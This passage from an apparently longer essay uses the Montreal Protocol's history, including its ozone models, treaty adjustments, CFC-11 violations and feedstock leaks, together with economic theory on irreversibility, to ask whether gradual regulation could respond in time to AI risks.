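The dates in these runs depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Prather's team let the gases grow by roughly 5 to 7% a year, and chlorine in the stratosphere reached 9 parts per billion in about 2002. Newman's team assumed 3% growth, and chlorine reached that level in the upper stratosphere in about 2019. Olaf Morgenstern's team put the same level at about 2030. The ozone loss from a given amount of chlorine is much more certain than the year it would have happened, so "two thirds of the ozone by 2065" is best read as the loss that a certain amount of gas would cause.

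None of the models includes government responses. In Newman and colleagues' run, production keeps growing by 3% a year even after an Arctic hole opens and the global average falls below the ozone-hole threshold. Garcia and colleagues suppose that a visible global collapse would bring a quick response, though they note that governments have responded inconsistently to slow environmental change. States that signed a treaty two years after the Halley paper would probably have acted before 2065. The 67% loss therefore assumes that governments never act. Signing in 1997 or 2007 would have led to a much smaller loss, which these runs do not estimate.

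The models do well where they can be compared with observations. Newman and colleagues' simulation of the past closely matched observed ozone, although it gave slightly too much ozone overall and an Antarctic vortex that was too cold and lasted too long. In their simulation with the treaty, chlorine peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then declined by 0.8% a year. Satellite measurements showed about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006 and the same rate of decline. A simpler model with a different design produced almost the same ozone losses after 2000, and Garcia's team reproduced the global collapse of ozone.

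All the observations, however, come from an atmosphere with less than about 5 parts per billion of equivalent chlorine, and the tropical collapse occurs at around 30. Models that agree at that level could share the same error, as the Academy's models did when they all left out reactions on clouds. Newman and colleagues list several processes that their model lacked, some of which would have reduced the simulated ozone loss. For example, a faster circulation shortens the lifetimes of CFCs by carrying them sooner to altitudes where sunlight destroys them. Their model took the amounts of gas as an input, so it could not include this effect.

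### If industry had used bromine

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Rowland and Molina. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought an ozone hole would probably have opened everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, before chemists had the knowledge or instruments to identify it. He concluded that humanity had been very lucky.

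Chlorine and bromine destroy ozone through the same kind of cycle, which Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, writes with an X that can stand for either element. Most stratospheric chlorine is held in inactive compounds, but the corresponding bromine compounds break up easily in sunlight, so a far larger share of the bromine stays active. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) gives Crutzen's figure for bromine as 45 times the effect of chlorine, a little below the 60 in the formula above. The simulated tropics of 2057 had only 0.11 parts per billion of methyl bromide, compared with 4.5 of CFC-12, yet the cycle that combines bromine with chlorine caused most of the ozone loss.

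A rough calculation supports Crutzen's date. In 1970 the two main CFCs carried about 0.4 parts per billion of chlorine. The same number of bromine atoms would have had the effect of 18 to 24 parts per billion of chlorine, which is about the level at which simulated global average ozone falls below 220 Dobson units.

The Antarctic hole would have come much earlier. If the amount of a gas grows by a fraction g each year, a gas that is k times as destructive reaches the same effect sooner by

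ln k / ln(1 + g) years.

With k = 45 and growth of 12 to 17% a year, the small hole of 1979 would have appeared 24 to 34 years earlier, between about 1945 and 1955. Halley Bay's record began in 1957, so Farman's group would have had no normal years to compare with and might have taken the springtime hole for a natural feature of Antarctica.

This calculation assumes that industry would have released as many bromine atoms as it did chlorine atoms, which is doubtful. Chlorine was a cheap by-product of making caustic soda, while bromine was scarce and expensive. DuPont therefore had a reason to choose chlorine, although Mother Jones, relaying an article by Brad Plumer, describes the two elements as interchangeable as far as anyone could tell and the choice as luck. Many bromine gases are also shorter-lived. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with bromine gives halon-1211, a gas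 used in fire extinguishers, and cuts the lifetime from 100 years to 16. If for such reasons only a tenth as much bromine had built up, the hole would still have come 10 to 13 years early, in the late 1960s, before Lovelock's voyage and the first prediction.

Manufacturers thus had an economic reason to choose chlorine, but the ozone layer played no part in the choice, and in that sense the extra time was luck. It was between one and three decades, and the whole response took 26 years even when counted from the first prediction. People gained other parts of the margin through their own efforts. Chemists investigated what happened to CFCs, and consumers and governments began cutting back on aerosol sprays in the 1970s, before anyone had found a hole. Premise 1 therefore holds for the gases that industry happened to make, but this gives little reason to expect that another technology, including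 AI, would leave as much time.

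## How the Montreal Protocol tightened its own rules

Time to respond is useful only if new measurements change what governments do. Premise 3 holds that they did, and we can test this fairly directly against the treaty's record. Between 1990 and 2018 the *parties*, the governments that have joined the treaty, adjusted its limits seven times and amended it five times. For the main ozone-depleting gases, they usually set a new limit within one to three years of the finding that prompted it. The response was much slower where nobody was checking an assumption against atmospheric measurements.

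### From a measurement to a binding limit

The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), includes changes made up to 2018. Under the treaty, a finding becomes a limit in five steps.

1. Every year each government reports how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported, and how much its factories used as *feedstock*, the raw material for other chemicals (Article 7).
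2. At least every four years, starting in 1990, the parties review the limits. They convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand, and the panels have a year to report (Article 6).
3. Governments may then propose an adjustment. The treaty's secretariat must circulate the proposal six months before the meeting that will decide on it (Article 2.9).
4. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
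5. The United Nations, as keeper of the treaty, notifies all parties of the decision. Six months later it binds them all, including any that voted against it.

Because of step 5, no single government can block a tighter limit or opt out of it. A government that objects can avoid the limit only by leaving the treaty, which takes a year. The parties have reached every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made holding out less attractive, though nobody can observe that directly.

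Adjustments always take effect more than six months after the vote because the six-month period starts with the notice. The parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a reprint by the US Marine Mammal Commission. For the adjustments of December 1995, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives a starting date of 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote.

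The parties need an amendment to add any new substance (Article 2.10), and amendments take longer because each state has to ratify them. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), in October 2016. UNEP's *OzoNews Volume XXVI* (2026) reported that Malta ratified it in early 2026, the last of the 27 EU countries to do so. About 25 of the treaty's 198 parties had still not joined by then.

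The panels' assessment schedule adds to the delay. According to NOAA, papers cited in the 2026 assessment had to be accepted by journals by 1 June 2026, and the panel submits the full report on 31 December. Governments could propose an adjustment early in 2027, adopt it that autumn and be bound by it by mid-2028. A finding that met the June deadline would therefore take about two years to lead to a binding limit, and one that narrowly missed it and waited for the next assessment would take about six. Governments can act sooner, because they meet every year and can ask the panels for a special report.

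Adjustments can also loosen a rule. In Quito in 2018, the parties widened the small allowance for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleting gases that replaced CFCs, to cover uses such as rocket engines and sprays for treating burns.

### What negotiators knew in 1987

The panels did not yet exist when governments agreed on the first limits. By then chemists had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, so few scientists doubted that the gases would destroy some ozone, but they disagreed about how much. The Academy's last estimate, a loss of 2 to 4%, assumed that releases would stay constant, but CFC production had begun to grow again in the early 1980s. With steady growth, the same models gave much larger losses.

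The Antarctic hole was a poor guide for negotiators because researchers still had three competing explanations for it, and CFCs were the cause in only one. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, wrote in his history *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had no part in the formal talks. He had an interest in presenting the treaty as an act of foresight, and the news from Antarctica must have worried ministers and voters. But the limits fit his account. The agreed 50% cut was a compromise rather than a figure derived from measurements. The United States had wanted cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community favoured a freeze and perhaps a cut of 20%.

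The original wording, which *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) reprints, made the halving automatic. It would take effect in 1998 unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted to cancel the cut therefore had to assemble that majority, and they had a decade of further research to support their case. The parties scheduled a deep cut on the basis of a theory and left themselves time to reconsider it as evidence came in. This was stricter than a ratchet as usually pictured, in which limits stay loose until evidence arrives.

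Governments signed the protocol only a few months before the evidence arrived. NASA announced the results of the Antarctic flights two weeks after the signing, and in March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Waiting a year would have done the atmosphere little harm, because the stock of CFCs changes slowly. Signing early mattered more because it created the review process, so governments already had a date for reconsidering the limits and a procedure for changing them when the proof came.

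### Five tightenings and the findings before them

Five decisions account for most of the change in the rules. The last column gives the time between the parties agreeing to each decision and the decision taking legal effect. In most cases, the new limits themselves applied years after that.

| Decision | Main change | Finding that preceded it | From finding to decision | From decision to legal force |
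|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze on the main CFCs, then a cut of 50% by 1998 | The 1974 prediction; the hole, reported in 1985 but unexplained | 13 years from the prediction, 2 from the hole | 15 months |
| London, June 1990 | End of the main CFCs by 2000; carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform added | Chlorine as the cause of the hole (1987); losses over the northern hemisphere (1988) | 2 to 3 years | 8 months for the adjustment, 25 for the amendment |
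| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End of the main CFCs by 1996; HCFCs and methyl bromide added | Losses over the middle latitudes in spring and summer (1991) | About 1 year | 10 months for the adjustment, 19 for the amendment |
| Montreal, September 2007 | End of HCFCs in developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040 | Later expected recovery (2006) and fast growth in HCFC use | About 1 year | 8 months |
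| Kigali, October 2016 | HFCs cut by 80 to 85% by the mid-2030s in rich countries and the mid-2040s in most others | Projections of the warming that HFCs would cause (2009) | 7 years | 26 months |

The Ozone Trends Panel's findings in 1988 had an unusually visible effect. On 4 March, the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, the panel reported that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3% from 1969 to 1986. On 24 March, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Because the company changed its position within three weeks, the findings very likely explain the timing, although DuPont was already working on substitutes and had less to lose than it would have had ten years earlier.

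The 1991 scientific assessment showed ozone loss over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when the sun is stronger and more people are outdoors. Until then, the clearest losses there had been in winter. The parties responded in Copenhagen by agreeing to end CFC production four years earlier than planned.

The allowances show how much these revisions mattered. Take the twelve years from 1994 to 2005, and measure CFC use in rich countries in units of one year's consumption at the 1986 level. Without a treaty, constant use would have come to 12 units. The 1987 text allowed 80% until mid-1998 and 50% afterwards:

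4.5 × 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.5 = 7.35 units

The London schedule allowed 80% in 1994, 50% in each of the next two years, 15% in each of the three after that and nothing from 2000, which adds up to 2.25 units if a year at 100% is one unit. The Copenhagen schedule allowed 25% in 1994 and 1995 and nothing from 1996, or 0.5 units. The original treaty removed 4.65 of the 12 units, and the two revisions removed another 6.85. These totals leave out exempt uses and production for developing countries, which had ten extra years to comply and ended most CFC use only in 2010.

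Some revisions were small. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties lowered one percentage in the formula for HCFC consumption in rich countries from 3.1% to 2.8%. A change that small would hardly have justified a new round of ratifications, so it probably depended on the adjustment procedure, which does not require them.

Each set of adjustments opens with a statement that the parties acted on the basis of the Article 6 assessments. The treaty requires that basis, so the statement is weak evidence that the assessments led to the new limits. The timing is better evidence. Thirteen years passed between the first prediction of ozone depletion and the first limits, but under the treaty a new limit followed the relevant finding within about three years and then within about one. The scientific evidence was also stronger after 1987, so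 the procedure does not explain all of the increase in speed.

HFCs contain no chlorine and barely harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. After Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009, governments argued for years over whether they belonged under the ozone treaty or the climate convention. This dispute, which had little to do with measurement, delayed the Kigali Amendment. The amendment became binding nearly ten years after the first proposal, compared with about 14 months for the 2007 adjustment. The parties can quickly tighten limits on gases they already control, but they have to negotiate again to add a new one.

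### Causes other than science

Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a blog essay, gives most of the credit to money and trade. Rich countries paid into a Multilateral Fund, which had spent over $4 billion by 2023 helping developing countries switch. Parties also could not trade controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. In 1975 DuPont had said it would give up CFCs only if the world's scientists agreed and regulators made a decision. It brought out substitutes once the treaty had made CFCs hard to sell.

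These causes better explain why nearly every country joined and complied than why the deadlines moved when they did. Rich countries had agreed to halve their own use before the London meeting created the fund. Substitutes did affect the dates, partly because governments also asked the expert panels how fast industry could switch and at what cost. When the panels reported that switching had become faster or cheaper, governments could set earlier deadlines. The treaty's feedback therefore covered the cost of acting as well as the state of the ozone layer.

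### CFC-11 after 2012

By 2010 the treaty had ended production of CFC-11 for nearly every use, and the only expected emissions came from old insulating foam and equipment. Scientists can calculate emissions from the amount of gas in the air:

emissions = change in the stock + stock ÷ atmospheric lifetime

In the decade up to 2012, somewhat more than 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 broke down each year, but the amount in the atmosphere fell by only about 50,000 tonnes. Old products such as foam must therefore have been releasing 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes a year. These emissions should have declined as the foam lost its remaining CFC-11.

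Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and suspected unreported production. Changes in stratospheric winds could also have reduced the destruction of the gas, which in some of their simulations could account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, as it would if emissions in the north had increased.

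The slowdown showed that someone was probably breaking the rules, but not where. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had traced part of the emissions. They used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which receive air from the Chinese mainland, and weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

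China responded with factory inspections and prosecutions. In 2021, Montzka's group reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly the average for 2008–2012. A companion paper by Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level, about 5,000 tonnes a year.

The response took about a year from the 2018 paper, but six or seven years from the start of the illegal production. Rigby's group could attribute only about 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, and no station was in a position to locate the rest. Much of the new CFC-11 went into foam that will leak for decades. Montzka's group estimated the amount stored this way at between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes, a wide range that reflects how little is known about the amount produced. WMO's *Expanding the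 Watch* calls the episode the "wake-up call" that made monitoring a priority.

### Leaks from chemical feedstocks

In the London Amendment of 1990, the parties changed the definition of "production" to exclude any amount that factories use up entirely as feedstock (Article 1.5). A molecule that becomes part of a plastic never reaches the stratosphere, so the exemption looked harmless. The parties also asked the treaty's technology panel how much feedstock escapes before it is used up. The panel answered that well-designed and well-managed plants lose about 0.5% of production. In 1994 it expected total losses to fall, because the main feedstock was carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out.

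Both expectations were wrong. Reimann and colleagues report that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that typically 3.6% of production escapes. Of that, 2.5 percentage points leak during manufacture, 0.5 in transport and storage, and 0.6 when the feedstock is converted into other chemicals. The leak rate is about seven times the assumed 0.5%, and the quantity used is more than two and a half times what it was in 2000. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what a 0.5% leak from the amount used in 2000 would have produced.

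Chemical companies now use these substances to make non-stick coatings, the plastic PVDF for car batteries, an insecticide and the refrigerants that replace HFCs. The treaty is partly responsible for the last use. Governments limited HFCs in Kigali to slow global warming, and industry turned to newer refrigerants, many of which are made with carbon tetrachloride, an older and more damaging substance than HFCs. This shift helped raise the use of carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock, which the treaty exempts, by 4 to 5% a year between 2014 and 2024.

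Scientists discovered the error through carbon tetrachloride. After 2010 they kept finding emissions of several tens of thousands of tonnes a year, more than the combined total from the sources they knew about, which were leaks at 0.5%, by-products of PVC manufacture, and old landfills. In 2016 an international group proposed that factories were losing more than scientists had assumed, and later work raised the leak rate for this substance to 4.3%. For the other feedstocks, researchers divided emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements by the production governments had reported, and got 2 to 4%.

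Reimann and colleagues projected what this means for the return of equivalent chlorine to its 1980 level over the middle latitudes.

| Share of feedstock production that escapes | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5% from 2024 onwards | 2066 |
| About 3.6%, as now | 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) |

The estimated delay is 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. The team assumed that production of most feedstocks would stop growing by 2034. If production kept growing until 2050 as it did in the last decade, the delay would be well over 10 years.

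Leaks are one of several reasons for the delay. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the date when chlorine is expected to return to earlier levels moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Recovery was therefore no closer in 2022 than it had been in 2006. Part of the change came from new ways of calculating chlorine and new estimates of how long the gases last, not from extra emissions.

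### Why one problem took years and the other decades

Scientists reported the illegal CFC-11 within six years, but the 0.5% estimate was thirty years old when the technology panel gave a figure of 3.6% in 2024. Both discoveries came from the same kind of measurement, so instruments alone do not explain the difference in speed.

Because the treaty banned nearly all CFC-11 production, scientists expected the gas to decline smoothly at a known rate. Any departure from that rate meant that something was wrong, most likely that someone was making the gas illegally. Scientists had no such forecast for feedstock leaks. Until about 2010, larger emissions from ordinary uses hid the leaks, and when the carbon tetrachloride budget failed to balance, researchers first had to rule out several other explanations, including landfills and errors in the estimate of the gas's lifetime. SciTechDaily reports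 that the leaks stand out now partly because the other sources have shrunk.

The rules also assigned responsibility for the unreported CFC-11 but left it open for feedstock losses. Unreported CFC-11 broke the treaty, so the Chinese government had a duty to act, and the parties could take up the matter at their next meeting without changing the text. A factory that loses 3.6% of its feedstock breaks no limit. Governments must report how much feedstock their factories use, but not how much escapes. The parties have written such a requirement before, since the Kigali Amendment obliges governments to report each plant's emissions of the by-product HFC-23. For ozone-depleting feedstocks, they only urged each other to keep losses low.

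The 0.5% figure also had no expiry date. It described well-run plants in the early 1990s, but the parties went on using it for all plants, in a different industry, and nobody was assigned to recheck it. Luke Western, one of the scientists behind the feedstock study, told SciTechDaily that unexpected emissions are often "just a mistake". That may be true of many leaks, but mistakes are harder to catch because operators who believe they are complying have no reason to look for them.

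Premise 3 is therefore true with a condition. The Montreal Protocol corrected itself quickly when it had a numerical limit, a forecast to compare with atmospheric measurements, and someone answerable for any difference. By contrast, an assumption built into one of its exemptions lasted a generation. The treaty could withstand this because the resulting harm was a delay of several years in a recovery that takes most of a century. If the harm had been irreversible, the same oversight might have been decisive.

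### The shrinking network

The CFC-11 and feedstock findings both depend on few instruments. Reimann and colleagues base their estimates of global emissions on 15 sites, from northern Canada to the South Pole, with none in Africa, South America or mainland Asia. The sites belong to NOAA and to AGAGE, an international network that measures trace gases. Fifteen sites are enough to estimate a worldwide total because long-lived gases mix through the lower atmosphere in about a year, but locating a source requires stations downwind of it, such as the two that detected the plumes from eastern China.

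Ozone needs a denser monitoring network because it varies with the weather from place to place and week to week. One of the main messages of WMO's latest ozone bulletin, published in September, is that monitoring the atmosphere is essential to inform policy (WMO, 2026). Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) summarised the warning more bluntly, reporting that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

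Satellites can fill only part of the gap, since their operators need ground stations to check the instruments for drift. Ross Salawitch and colleagues also warned in *The Imminent Data Desert* (2025) that the satellite instruments that map chlorine compounds throughout the stratosphere were nearing the end of their lives without replacements.

Losing ozone stations would make it harder to tell whether ozone is responding to falling chlorine as the models predict, or whether something else, such as a changing climate or a substance that nobody has thought to control, is holding it back. Governments could still detect another illegal factory, because the gas-monitoring network would pick up its emissions. Closing a station with a long record, such as Halley's, would leave a gap that later funding could not fill. The Protocol sets deadlines for production and reports, but it does not require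 any government to keep a station open.

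## Theory and laboratory games on waiting to learn

Governments that wait for evidence learn more, but they may learn it too late to act on it. Economists have analysed this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for land development and pollution. Their models show when gradual rules are enough and when only early precaution helps, which is the step from premise 4 to premise 5. Researchers have also tested whether small groups of volunteers act in time to prevent a simulated disaster when they do not know where the danger begins.

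### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to irreversible acts when the decision-maker could learn more by waiting. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year and called it the *irreversibility effect*.

Suppose a town can stock its lake with a foreign fish that nobody could ever remove again. Fishing would bring in 10 (in millions of dollars) in the first year. By the end of that year, biologists will know whether the species is harmless. There is a 70% chance that it is, in which case it will be worth 40 over all later years. There is a 30% chance that it will wipe out the native fish, at a loss of 60. The town expects the following from its three options:

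Release now: 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 20
Never release: 0
Wait a year, then release only if harmless: 0.7 × 40 = 28

An analyst who compared only "now" with "never" would recommend release. Waiting is better by 8, even though the town gives up the first year's 10. The reason is that the biologists' finding is worth 18. With it, the town can expect 28 from the later years. Without it, the best the town could expect from those years is 10, by releasing the fish and hoping. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value of information in general form. If B is the uncertain benefit of the later years and E stands for the average weighted by probability, then

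option value = E[max(0, B)] − max(0, E[B]) = 28 − 10 = 18

It can never be negative, because someone who will know the answer can always do what they would have done without knowing it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, counts only the net gain from waiting, which is 8 here. Under either definition, the town should release the fish at once only if the first year brings in more than 18.

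Waiting is worthwhile only if releasing the fish is irreversible and the town will learn something. If the town could remove the fish at no cost after a year, it should release them immediately, since it would collect the first 10 and still have the 28. If the biologists would learn nothing, waiting would only lose the first year's income.

Few economists have measured how much this matters in practice. According to the OECD chapter, a study of Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that the amount worth preserving depended more on ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about a polluted lake in Iowa, 158 people valued being able to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

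### When precaution is also hard to undo

The town's irreversible step was an action, but in pollution control it is usually a failure to act, which Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, call "the sin of omission rather than commission". Precaution also has costs, and some of them can't be recovered. A government that makes its power companies close their coal plants cannot get the money back if the climate turns out to be less sensitive to greenhouse gases than feared.

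Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compared the two losses. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today to avoid environmental damage it cannot repair, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control to avoid buying equipment that proves useless. Which motive is stronger depends on the case.

Suppose the town's factories discharge waste into the lake, and there is a 30% chance that the waste is harmful. A treatment plant costs 30 and has no resale value. If the waste is harmful, the first year's discharge costs the town 20 and letting it continue costs another 200. The biologists will again know in a year. The expected costs are:

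Build now: 30
Never build: 0.3 × 220 = 66
Wait a year, then build only if harmful: 0.3 × (20 + 30) = 15

The town should build the plant now if it expects to learn nothing, but it expects an answer within a year, so it should wait. The prospect of learning is a reason for less early precaution here, whereas with the fish it was a reason for more. A companion paper by Kolstad, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, reached a similar result in a model of the climate and the economy, and suggested that a temporary carbon tax may do better than a permanent one.

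*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that expecting better information later does not necessarily justify deeper cuts in greenhouse gases now, contrary to what some economists had inferred from the work of 1974. In 1980 Larry Epstein had identified two conditions that would each guarantee the irreversibility effect, but even the simplest model of global warming meets neither. The intuition is that being unable to remove gas constrains only those who would later want to remove it. Governments that will still be emitting can make up for an early excess by emitting less later.

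Attitudes to risk matter too. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence, which measures how much they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the preference formula economists use most often, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, and most estimates are higher. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the original result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though not when people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one period to another. Theory therefore identifies what determines whether an uncertain regulator should start strict or loose, but gives no general answer. For a ratchet, the most important factor is whether the information arrives in time.

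### The timing condition

The town was right to delay the treatment plant because the lake could still be saved after a year. Suppose instead that the waste, if harmful, ruins the lake for good within six months. The biologists' report would then come too late to save the lake, and waiting would do as much harm as never building the plant.

| Expected cost | Lake recoverable when the results arrive | Lake lost before the results arrive |
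|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, build only if harmful | 15 | 66 |
| Never build | 66 | 66 |

Both columns use the same probabilities and prices. Only the speed of the damage differs, and that difference reverses the ranking of waiting and building now.

Fisher and Hanemann define a *critical period* as one in which a government that fails to act could never expect to gain by acting later, whatever it learned in the meantime. Information that arrives after a missed critical period can no longer change the decision, so the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting immediately. They found that in earlier periods the prospect of learning can strengthen or weaken that case, because the government can still use what it learns before the critical period. Whether a period is critical depends on what people value as well as on biology. A lake could lose its trout without passing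 a critical period if people cared little about trout and other benefits of control remained.

Translated into dates, their result is the condition given at the start, that a ratchet protects people from irreversible harm only if the warning time is longer than the response time. The response time is itself a sum:

response time = time to confirm + time to decide + time to comply + time for the harm to stop growing

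For ozone, the four steps took about 15 years from the report of the hole.

| Step | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the cause of the hole | 1985 to 1987 | 2 |
| Decide to end the main CFCs by 1996 | 1987 to 1992 | 5 |
| Comply, in rich countries | 1992 to 1996 | 4 |
| Chlorine in the stratosphere stops growing | 1996 to about 2000 | 4 |

The simulated world without a treaty lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065. If that year is the point of no return, the warning time is 80 years and the margin is 65. A stricter choice is when average global ozone falls below the ozone-hole threshold, shortly before 2040, which leaves a margin of about 40 years. Both are better read as dates by which the harm to people and ecosystems would have been beyond repair. Neither is a proven point of no return for the ozone layer itself, which partly recovered in a simulation even after emissions continued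 until 2057.

The margin is the same whether the count starts in 1985 or 1974, because the earlier date adds 11 years to both the warning time and the response time.

The growth rate matters much more. The time a growing quantity takes to reach a given multiple is proportional to 1/ln(1 + g), as in the bromine calculation, so the 80 years at the simulated 3% a year would shrink to about 41 at 6%, 21 at 12% and 15 at 17%. CFC production grew by between 12% and 17% a year until 1974. This rough calculation treats the stock of gas as growing at the same rate as production, and no industry keeps up such growth for long. But it suggests that if the industry's early growth had continued, the same 15-year response would have left a margin of only a few years, or none.

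Now suppose the warning time is six months. Even at their fastest, the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed about a year to get from a finding to a decision, and the notice period before an adjustment becomes binding is another six months, so no ratchet of this kind could help. The limits would have to be in force already, or governments would have to agree in advance on limits that take effect automatically when someone observes a particular sign.

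A short warning time does not justify every precaution. The plant in the right-hand column is worth building because the chance of harm is 30%. If the chance were below 30/220, or about 14%, the expected loss would be less than the plant's cost of 30, and the town would do better to take the risk. Someone who argues for strict limits because a ratchet would fail against an AI catastrophe also has to show that the catastrophe is likely enough, or bad enough, to justify them.

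Nobody knows the warning time beforehand, either. If the point of no return is equally likely to arrive in any year, and the average warning time is m years, the chance that a response lasting R years finishes first is e^(−R/m). With an average warning time of ten years, a two-year response succeeds 82% of the time, a five-year response 61%, and one as long as the ozone response 22%. Even when the average warning time is twice as long as the response, the response fails 39% of the time.

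### What the condition leaves out

People can act before there is any sign of harm, as they did with CFC sprays in the 1970s. This slowed the growth of the stock and lengthened the warning time for later responses. The steps of a response can also overlap, as when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still confirming the cause of the ozone hole. The total length of the four steps is therefore an upper limit on the response time of a government willing to start one step before finishing the last.

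The condition also counts a response as successful once the harm stops growing, however much damage it has already done, so it leaves out the skin cancers caused by the slow start of the Montreal Protocol. It further assumes that the harm leaves people able to respond, which is doubtful for an AI catastrophe that builds gradually. If AI systems had weakened courts, newspapers and elections, governments would take longer to confirm the harm and decide what to do, so the response time would grow while the remaining warning time shrank.

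Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives with time or from separate research, but they note in a footnote that the case for control is weaker if the only way to learn about the harm is to let the activity continue. AI companies make a similar argument when they say that releasing models in stages teaches them and the public about risks. The argument is sound for harms that first appear early and on a small scale, but not for a harm that is already catastrophic and irreversible when it first appears, because the information would come too late to use.

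### Trial and error, entrenchment and the evidence dilemma

The argument that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He wrote that humanity has learned to manage fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, but that against existential risks it would have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before anything happens. In terms of the timing condition, he assumes there may be no accepted sign before the catastrophe.

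That assumption is stronger than his conclusion needs, and it may be false. A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, and people can learn from each of them separately. Airlines have made flying safer by investigating near misses, and nuclear powers have learned from false alarms without fighting a nuclear war with each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, leaving time for ordinary correction, and they recommend putting more effort into helping society absorb shocks than into preventing one particular disaster. Their advice depends heavily on this forecast, because if AI spreads faster, there may be too few small failures to learn from.

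Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a permanent halt to technological progress. If precaution against AI could cause one, for example through a world government that nobody could remove, both sides of the decision would be irreversible, as in Kolstad's model. Most proposals are much less drastic. A government can lift a pause on training large models, although people who needed the delayed benefits during the pause may have lost them.

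Harms that are serious but fall short of the end of humanity raise a different difficulty, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. This *Collingridge dilemma* means that response time increases as a technology spreads, so a regulator who waits starts later and then needs longer to make changes.

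Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could correct quickly and cheaply once they discovered a mistake, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this advice would favour running a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw it, over publishing its parameters. The ozone case shows that people can overcome entrenchment. CFCs were in refrigerators and air conditioners all over the world by 1985, yet rich countries ended nearly all of their CFC production within eleven years.

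The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the current form of this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI can improve in sudden jumps, while evidence about its risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may be unprepared for a harm they can no longer prevent. Both of Kolstad's losses are possible here, and nobody knows how long the warning time is.

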